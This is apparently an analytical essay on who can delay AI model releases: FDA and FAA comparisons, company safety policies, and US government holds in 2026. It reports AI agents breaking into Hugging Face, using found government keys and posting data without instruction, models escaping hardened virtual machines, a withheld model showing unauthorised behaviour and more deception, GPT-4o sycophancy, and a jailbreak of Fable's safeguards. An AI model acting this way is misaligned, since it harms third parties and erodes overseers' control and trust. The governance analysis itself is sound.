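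The FDA's close contact with Biogen is consistent with capture, but patient groups had also campaigned hard for approval. Officials who wanted to help people with an untreatable disease could have made the same decision without considering Biogen's profits. Carpenter and Moss's test would require critics to show that the company's influence, rather than the patients', moved the agency away from the public interest.

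Companies may also influence regulators through the prospect of a later job. Bien and Prasad (2016), in the *BMJ*, traced 55 FDA doctors who had reviewed drugs for cancer and blood disorders. Twenty-six had left the agency, and 15 of those went on to work for or advise drug companies. These figures show how common the move is, but not whether it affected anyone's decisions. Drug companies want to hire people who understand drug review, and an official might impress them as easily by being rigorous as by being lenient.

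Evidence from other agencies is mixed. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and that this leniency led to weaker patents. But deHaan and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, found that lawyers at the US financial regulator who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher in their cases, perhaps to show their skill. The revolving-door problem is worse in AI, because the few people able to test a frontier model can earn far more at a developer than in government.

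Large drug companies often get decisions faster than small ones, but this does not necessarily mean they have captured the regulator. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, used a mathematical model to show that an honest regulator would also move faster for companies whose work it knows well. In the *New York Review of Books*, Marcia Angell, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, portrayed the FDA as too passive. Carpenter replied that new FDA leaders had reopened old decisions on medical devices, and that warning letters about advertising to consumers had more than doubled since 2008. An agency wholly controlled by the industry would have little reason to send such letters, though their number can't show whether the FDA approved the right drugs.

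### Pressure from politicians

Politicians can also overrule the FDA's professional staff. In 2011 the agency was ready to let girls of any age buy Plan B, an emergency contraceptive, without a prescription. Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary, publicly overruled it, which no one in that post had done before. A federal judge corrected the mistake more than a year later, in 2013, when he ordered the government to lift the restrictions and called the decision politically motivated.

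More recent conflicts have involved vaccines. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's vaccine division, left under pressure in March 2025 and accused the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., of wanting support for misinformation. A few days later the agency missed its deadline for deciding on Novavax's Covid vaccine, after reports that a senior political appointee had intervened. In May it approved the vaccine only for older people and those with a condition that put them at higher risk.

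Companies that want lighter regulation don't necessarily benefit from a weaker regulator. In *A Letter to FDA Commissioner Marty Makary*, biotechnology executives complained of missed deadlines, cancelled meetings and policies that changed without warning. In their survey, 82% of respondents worried about the FDA's ability to function. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, but companies that spend years on a drug have an interest in stable rules.

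Openness would make political interference easier to spot. CSPI, a consumer advocacy group, interviewed 38 experts and reviewed 115 journal articles on the FDA's transparency (CSPI 2026). It notes that critics have long found the agency too secretive, especially about product approvals and safety actions. Even so, the FDA must follow a published law and explain a refusal to the company. The Cato Institute opposes an FDA-style agency for AI but considers the FDA's procedure better than the White House's informal vetting of models in 2026, because an established process provides reasons and a way to appeal.

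### Applying the record to AI

An AI authority would probably have to delegate, as the FAA does, because most of the experts work for the developers. The MAX case suggests that the authority should check new and dangerous capabilities itself, approve the company employees who do the rest, and protect them if they report problems. It should also require another review if the developer changes a model after testing. Boeing's late changes to MCAS left some officials relying on an assessment of a weaker system, and a developer could similarly make an assessment outdated by giving a model new tools or removing a safeguard before launch.

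The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX as a modification of the original 737 from 1967, which spared Boeing much of the work that a new design would have required. AI developers release frequent updates, and an authority that reviewed only "new" models would give them a reason to call every model an update. The authority would do better to base its reviews on how much a model's abilities have changed.

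The difference in testing is harder to overcome. Researchers in a cancer trial can count how many patients are alive after a year, and aircraft engineers can look up how often a sensor fails. There is no accepted test for loss of control, in which a model acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it, and a model may behave better when it detects a test. Aircraft engineers' risk calculations also rely on parts failing independently, but every copy of a model has the same flaws. An authority could ask developers for an argument that their model is safe and have experts challenge that argument, but it couldn't yet set a pass mark like the FDA's.

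At the pace of Anthropic's Mythos releases, a ten-month review could also easily end after the developer had replaced the model. Adding reviewers would shorten the review only up to a point, because some tests take weeks however many people run them. The authority would have to begin its work while the developer was still training the model, much as the FDA settled its standard for Covid vaccines months before the trial results arrived.

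## How AI companies have used their own power to hold back models

An AI developer can hold back its own model without waiting for an agency review. Its staff have already run the tests, and its executives can decide the same day. OpenAI and Anthropic both used this power in 2026, though doing so put them at some disadvantage. Whether the public can rely on it depends on who makes the decision inside each company and how easily the company can change its rules when a competitor is about to launch.

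### OpenAI's safety committee

Executives make most release decisions at OpenAI. Under the company's published safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and the company's leaders accept or reject the advice. If a model's dangerous abilities reach the "High" level, OpenAI promises not to deploy it until the company judges that safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, it also promises safeguards during development.

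OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the nonprofit that controls the company's commercial business, can overrule the executives and halt a release even if the framework's thresholds would allow it. OpenAI confirmed this power in October 2025, when it wanted to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The campaign group Not For Private Gain adds that the plan gave the nonprofit no explicit role in AI safety. The committee has its present position partly because the two attorneys general, both elected officials, bargained for it.

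Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the company's safety committee has a contractual right to approve its actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see the same information. When making safety decisions, OpenAI's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI must notify California before it materially changes the committee's authority, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

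The memorandum gives the attorney general advance notice of such a change but no vote on it. It does not require OpenAI to announce when the committee halts a model or approves one over staff objections. It also allows all but two of the nonprofit's directors to sit on the company's board, so many of them may be overseeing their own decisions.

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the OpenAI nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The nonprofit's board did try to assert itself in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, citing a lack of candour but no particular model. Altman was back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. A committee that halted a major product against the executives' wishes could meet the same resistance.

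Under Delaware law, the attorney general also represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". It is an odd arrangement, because the voters of one small American state elect the official who represents everyone a release affects.

### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer the final decision on whether to deploy a model. The officer is a member of staff, and the first two people to hold the post were co-founders of the company. The chief executive and the officer explain their reasoning in Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, and share each decision with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust elects a majority of the board and is meant to keep investors from controlling the company's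 mission.

The board and the trust must themselves approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that the model adds little risk, given what rivals' models can already do. A second check is sensible here because almost any developer in a crowded market could make that argument.

The trust's other powers mostly concern information. It can demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it approves the choice of reviewer. But reviewers get 30 days to comment, so they may finish after the model launches. Anthropic is required to commission a review only if the report covers a model capable of automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Staff provide another check, because at least 200 employees receive the full report and anyone can report a suspected breach anonymously. About once a year, a separate outside review covers whether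 Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

Anthropic can also change the policy. The chief executive and the officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company has published nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Some changes strengthened outside scrutiny. In April, for instance, Anthropic gave the trust its power to demand reviews, according to the company's page of policy updates.

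### What the third version changed about pausing

Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below an acceptable level. However, the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival was about to build an equally dangerous model without adequate protection, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the danger and pressed the US government to regulate.

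Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, dropped the general promise. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer commits to doing the latter alone. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

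Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both limited to models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If it has such a model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

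Neither promise applies if several companies are close together and one of them is careless. In the unilateralist's curse model, the careless company makes the dangerous release, and Anthropic argues that pausing wouldn't prevent it. That argument is reasonable when one careless company could create the danger anyway. It is weaker if each release adds danger of its own, for example because more people get access or a second model has different flaws. It also lets every company justify continuing by pointing to the others.

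Anthropic gave up an obligation to pause, but in April it clarified in Version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. Version 3.4 adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing even when neither promise applies.

Critics think the obligation was the policy's main purpose. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accuses the company of abandoning hard barriers to release in favour of arguments that the company itself finds reasonable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, call the revision the policy's most significant so far. A defender could reply that the old policy promised more than the company would have delivered under pressure, and that an honest account of its intentions is more useful to a government deciding whether to regulate. Anthropic itself writes that it would probably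 be best for third parties to decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

Anthropic has also changed its thresholds. In February, a model counted as able to dramatically speed up AI research if it could compress two years of earlier progress into one. By July, overall progress had to be twice as fast as both its expected pace and its fastest sustained pace without AI help. AI also had to be a plausible cause of the doubling, and further acceleration had to seem likely. Anthropic would not consider this test met if progress were steady only because AI was making up for a slowdown elsewhere. Its stated reason, that the threshold is meant to detect runaway improvement, is a serious one. But Anthropic both writes the definition and decides whether its own model meets it, and its promises to delay depend on that decision.

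### Google DeepMind and the rival clauses

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" for dangers such as cyberattacks. When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A governance body inside the company must accept that argument before general release. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, finds capability thresholds in nine companies' policies, including those of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

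All three companies also leave room to respond to competitors. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and it must remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

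| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who normally decides | Company leaders, advised by a safety group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal governance body |
| Who else has a formal say | The nonprofit board's safety committee | The board and trust, if the case rests on marginal risk | No separate body like OpenAI's nonprofit or Anthropic's trust |
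| Who can change the rules | OpenAI, with notice to California if the committee's authority changes | The board, after consulting the trust | Google |
| If a rival is less careful | May lower its requirements, on conditions | Makes no general promise to delay | May not follow its framework in full |

These clauses make each company's caution depend partly on its least careful competitor. OpenAI's written conditions are the most demanding, but no outsider has to confirm that it has met them. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework by August 2026 because much of the text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

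### GPT-2 and Mythos Preview

OpenAI's first well-known hold was on GPT-2, which it announced in February 2019. It published only a small version at first, fearing that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two graduate students at Brown University had built and published their own copy.

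GPT-2 is weak by current standards, and critics at the time accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity. The feared flood of fake news never came, but this does not prove that the delay was a mistake, because OpenAI used the nine months to look for misuse while it could still change its plans. The copy made at Brown shows that one company can achieve little by holding back a model that others can soon build.

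In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that defend software and networks. It hoped they would find and fix weaknesses before attackers had similar tools. Fable 5, the public model of the same class, followed less than three months later.

Restricting access in this way is a sensible response to an ability that helps both attackers and defenders, and it lets a company keep some of its sales. But Anthropic chose who received the head start, which affects every organisation left out. Anthropic also profits if large customers come to see early access to its models as essential. The launch was powerful advertising too, because Anthropic was telling the public that it had built something too strong to sell to them.

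### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, so the harm came before any release. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused training for two weeks (Fortune, 2026).

It also set rules for future pauses. Automated monitors are supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or test. No regulator described in earlier sections could act within an hour. But the monitors rely partly on the reasoning that models write out as they work. Researchers, including some at Anthropic, have found that this reasoning doesn't always reflect what a model is really doing.

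eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing power for OpenAI's new safeguards at 20% during development and predicts slower releases. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that many jobs remained paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems. Anthropic argued that its own guardrails already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Axios reports that both companies were slowing or staging some releases, but neither was stopping.

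On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was its first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person directing each step. By 11 September, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra with stronger safeguards. As the company's framework allows, its highest danger rating led to conditions on the release but did not block it.

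Around that time, Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, points out that agreement would be difficult. Siddiqui also reports that demand for Astra had left OpenAI so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company that can't serve all its customers loses less by delaying its next product. The shortage therefore makes the offer weaker evidence of what OpenAI would sacrifice for safety, though it doesn't show that Altman's concern was insincere.

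The second pause came later that month. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI disclosed two incidents from the summer on 25 September and hours later decided to stop training. In one, its agents found developer keys for accessing data at the US Department of Education, though they gathered only public information. In the other, agents took freely available information from the financial regulator and posted it elsewhere online without being told to.

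OpenAI later gave a different account in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which dated the pause from 20 September to 1 October and attributed it to a research model that had gained limited access to the internet. If those dates are right, the pause had lasted five days before the public heard about it. Outsiders can't easily tell which event prompted the decision. The government wasn't forcing OpenAI to act, since President Trump had just told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

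The pause led to lasting changes. OpenAI moved frontier training to systems with no live internet connection, and a central control can now cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also had its strongest models attack the new defences. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet among the weaknesses the models found. An outside inspector without access to those models might have missed these weaknesses.

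OpenAI also began to require written arguments for safety. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, proposed that no frontier run using reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) should continue without structured safety documents. It called a full safety case "an aspirational north star" because each new level of ability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and again before release.

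### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) says the company had planned to release it in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) explains that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour. The Wall Street Journal reported that tests had also found more deception.

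OpenAI never announced a release date for GPT-6.1 after that. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited about a month longer than planned for an improved model.

Of the holds so far, this one is the best evidence that a company can restrain itself. The model was nearly ready to sell, and Altman was due to speak at OpenAI's annual developer conference the next day. The reason for the hold also made the model look bad. GPT-2 and Mythos Preview sounded impressive because OpenAI and Anthropic presented them as too powerful, but customers have little reason to admire a model that goes beyond its instructions.

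Even so, the public learned of the decision from a newspaper, and OpenAI confirmed it a day before AI executives were to meet the president. Beaumont reports that researchers raised the concerns but mentions no role for the Safety and Security Committee, so it is unclear whether the committee used its power or the executives acted first. OpenAI also set the standard that GPT-6.1 failed and GPT-6.2 passed.

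### Releases that went ahead

The same companies have released other models despite warnings or before publishing the evidence. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and it began to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that some expert testers inside the company had thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. The testers had no veto, and OpenAI launched the update because automated tests and a trial with users looked good. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

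That month the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* reported that some testers now had days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One tester said that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. That may well be true for known dangers, but people still need time to look for unknown ones.

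Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published its first safety report on the model weeks later. In August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking an international safety pledge. Google said it was meeting its commitments. Because the report came late, users were relying on the model before outsiders could check Google's tests, though the delay doesn't mean that Google skipped them.

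Anthropic has admitted smaller lapses. In a review of its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished one set of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It concluded that the risk to safety was minimal, then extended the interval between tests from three months to six because the shorter one encouraged rushed work. Anthropic deserves credit for the admission, and the longer interval may produce better tests, but a regulated company would have had to convince a regulator that the risk was minimal and that the longer interval was justified.

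### Money and control at Anthropic

Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public shows who could resist pressure to release a model. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026), trustees who may not directly own company stock elect most of the board. On almost everything else, a single share held through a company belonging to the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote, so ordinary shareholders will have almost no control.

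Other shareholders can't outvote the founders, so investors who want quicker profits can't overturn a decision to delay a model, but shareholders can't overturn a decision to hurry one either. The trust could respond by replacing directors, though that would be slow if the launch were a week away, and the company can amend the trust's powers. The founders' control lasts until fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days. Each has promised to give away 80% of their shares, which weakens their personal financial motive, and they can do so without losing their vote.

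Anthropic still needs money. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports quarterly revenue of $17 billion, an operating loss of $567 million and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, or roughly 13 years of revenue at that rate. If holding back a new model for a month cost Anthropic a tenth of that month's revenue, it would lose about $570 million, roughly doubling the quarter's operating loss, assuming its costs stayed the same. Anthropic could survive that, but a year-long hold would be much harder to afford because the company would still have to pay most of its bills.

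The founders may sincerely want to be cautious and still feel this pressure. They could also tell themselves that keeping the company at the frontier serves its mission, which is close to the argument for dropping the general promise to pause. Shareholder control would probably be worse, but founder control leaves the public dependent on the judgement of seven people it did not choose.

### Decisions that outsiders never see

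The public record includes only the holds that somebody announced or leaked. A company might cancel a dangerous model early without disclosing it, so the record would make companies look less cautious than they are. A company might also overrule its safety staff and release a model that happens to cause no visible harm, which would make its judgement look better than it was. Outsiders can't tell which happens more often.

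Companies could disclose how many models their safety staff objected to, and how many of those they released, while keeping the details of dangerous abilities secret. Researchers could argue about the FDA's deadlines because even people who distrusted the agency could count the dates and outcomes of its decisions. No AI company has published a comparable record of its safety staff's objections.

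## How the US government restricted model releases in 2026

At the start of 2026, Congress had never passed a law for blocking AI models. US officials had testing agreements with a few companies and powers meant for other purposes, including export controls. By the end of June, they had cut off access to one frontier model and delayed the launch of another.

### Testing agreements and Order 14409

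On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their frontier models before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that those earlier agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests. CAISI could now examine most of the leading American models, but it could only advise.

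Officials wanted to see models early because of Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability had led Anthropic to restrict it in April. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in early May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched that ability and that the White House was considering an executive order. RUSI notes that President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, the same day Anthropic announced wider access to Mythos.

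The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers hacking but not other dangers, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen would qualify for review only if it was also good at breaking into computers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying, uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days end when the first partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, although press accounts often describe the process as a review before public release.

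The section that sets up this process does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. But that limit applies only to that section, and another clause preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, so an official could restrict a model under a different law without violating the order. The order also creates no right enforceable in court, so a company that felt misled could not sue under it. Ten days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used export-control law against Anthropic.

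### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but only Fable had the strong safeguards meant for general use. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. RUSI quotes it as citing "emerging and foundational technologies" on which national security depends. Anthropic said that evening that the letter gave no details of the concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

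The evidence came from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way to get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration maintained that Amazon had raised the problem and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously.

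Anthropic considered the finding minor. In its later tests, several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit code. If that is right, attackers could still get the same help from other models despite the order, including from Kimi, whose Chinese developer was outside Lutnick's authority.

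Officials still had a reason to worry. Anthropic itself considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Since Fable is the same model behind safeguards, a complete bypass would have given that ability to anyone with an account. One narrow bypass shows that the safeguards can fail, though not that a complete bypass exists. The government has not published its own assessment, so outsiders have only the test results of the company that wanted the order lifted.

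### How an export law reached a hosted model

Export-control law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. If a company shares controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States, the law also treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The directive could therefore reach foreigners living in America, including those who work for Anthropic.

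The department also had to treat using a model over the internet as exporting it. The legal basis for this step is weaker, because Fable's weights stayed on the servers and users abroad received only its answers. Earlier Commerce guidance had generally not treated using software on a remote server as exporting it. Lutnick's later letters refer to licences to export the models, which suggests he thought remote access counted as an export, but the department has not publicly explained why it would.

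The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. It warns clients that the restriction could reach well beyond people who log in to a chatbot. For example, a foreign employee might use the model indirectly through their company's sales software or a coding tool. Neither Anthropic nor its customers could easily sort these indirect requests by the user's nationality.

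The wording that RUSI quotes resembles that of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of agency actions. A company could still argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. There is no sign that Anthropic sued over the directive, and no court ruled on it before Lutnick withdrew it.

### What Anthropic changed and promised

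Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic reports that the classifier stops the technique from Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, and for foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he dropped the licence requirement for both models in return for the promises on security, standards and reporting described in the first section. According to Sobhan, Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

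According to its own published account, Anthropic offered to give officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Its engineers would work alongside government testers, and it would supply computing power for the tests. It would also report serious jailbreaks promptly and share its fixes so that officials could test them.

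These promises cover much of what Order 14409 had left voluntary. Anthropic might have agreed to most of them anyway, since it had already let the government test models for nearly two years and had helped with the order. But it made them while its best models were switched off, and breaking its promises could now bring the controls back.

### GPT-5.6

The second restriction was a request from two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, that OpenAI launch GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch.

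OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but only about 20 companies got access that day. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the companies, while OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said only that their participation had been "shared with the government". OpenAI could have ignored a government objection if it was only sharing the names, but not if it needed approval.

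OpenAI's own tests gave only limited support for the delay. GPT-5.6 had not reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. The model found flaws in the software behind two major web browsers but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests can't cover every way people might use a model and gave this as one reason for a phased release.

Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. But OpenAI also wrote that it did not want such a process to become the long-term default, and that it had agreed because this was "the strongest path to broader availability". That explanation makes sense only if OpenAI expected that refusing would delay the full launch even longer. The Center for American Progress cites a report that the administration gave the launch a "green light" on 8 July, and OpenAI released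 the model widely the next day.

| Model | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, for approved organisations | 12 June | 26 June | 14 days |
| Fable 5 | 12 June | Order lifted 30 June, access restored 1 July | 18 days, or 19 for users |
| GPT-5.6, for the general public | 26 June | Cleared 8 July, launched 9 July | 12 days, or 13 for users |

These holds were short compared with a drug review, but less so compared with the time before a model is replaced. If a company replaces its best model every three months, 18 days is a fifth of the time that model is its newest.

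### Choosing who gets early access

Until July, Anthropic chose which organisations could use Mythos through a programme called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar one called Daybreak. On 17 July, CNBC reported, citing two anonymous sources, that the administration was taking over these choices (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). Officials would approve partners through a new clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which Quartz (2026) describes as a centralised government body. The White House replied that participation was voluntary.

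Under Order 14409, developers and officials were supposed to choose the partners together. If CNBC's sources are right, officials now had the final say. The choice determines which hospitals, banks and governments get a head start on attackers. The Center for American Progress raises the possibility that officials could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. No one has shown that officials did anything like this, but outsiders would struggle to find out without a public list of partners or criteria.

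### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework required by the order had been ready on time. Staff presented it the next day to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others. Only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called this "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026).

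Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, report that the White House's AI vetting framework exempts open models. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, adds that the exemption applies for now and that the national cyber director, the treasury secretary and the commerce secretary lead the work together.

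The exemption for open-weight models is misplaced, because Lutnick could have Fable switched off within hours but couldn't withdraw an open-weight model once people had downloaded it. Officials may have decided that American open models were not yet dangerous enough to need testing, or that testing them would achieve little while Chinese developers published theirs without American review. Either could be a good reason, but the public can't examine the officials' reasoning.

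Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked four agencies on 7 August for the framework, its legal basis and the names of the participants. It sued them under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September. *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (Protect Democracy, 2026) argued that the records were urgent because new models were already going through the secret review. The group later received 132 pages, but officials had blacked out almost everything except the names of two people involved (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026).

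TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* reports the government's defence that tests related to national security may contain classified information and that officials don't have to publicise even unclassified material. The first point is reasonable, since a published test could show attackers what to look for and developers how to pass. But it doesn't explain why the government would hide which models are covered, how long a review lasts or how a company can challenge the result. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, reports in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the framework was still secret on 13 October. The records suit could force the government to publish more, but it won't decide whether the June directive was lawful.

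### Licensing, retaliation or prudence

The White House says participation is voluntary, and the text of Order 14409 supports this. Companies also have their own reasons to cooperate, such as government contracts and being warned if officials find a flaw. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University quoted by 高, calls the arrangement "soft compliance". In her view, a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security.

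The Center for American Progress calls the arrangement de facto licensing but concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done much the same. It is concerned that one president can make these decisions alone and in secret. It fears that officials could demand changes to what a model says before allowing its release, and cites Trump's earlier order against "woke AI".

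The Cato Institute has a similar fear, although it opposes approval regulation in principle. It argues that an administration can retaliate against an AI company whenever it finds a usable legal tool, and that the danger is greater because people use AI to express themselves. Londono (2026) repeated in October, in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, that few clear rules limit the government's power to punish AI firms. The two think tanks disagree about regulation, but both want Congress to set limits, which strengthens the case against the procedure. However, both warn mainly about what officials could do, and neither shows that officials have demanded political changes to a model's answers.

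Defenders of the restrictions think the risk of cyberattacks justified quick action. Sobhan reports that the administration worried about misuse by Chinese and Russian military or intelligence agencies, and that the CIA's director compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Events in July made the general concern more credible. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Forlini reports that Anthropic later confirmed three similar break-ins by its own models. But these incidents happened during testing and did not involve a customer bypassing the safeguards on a released product, so they support controls inside companies more than they support the June directive.

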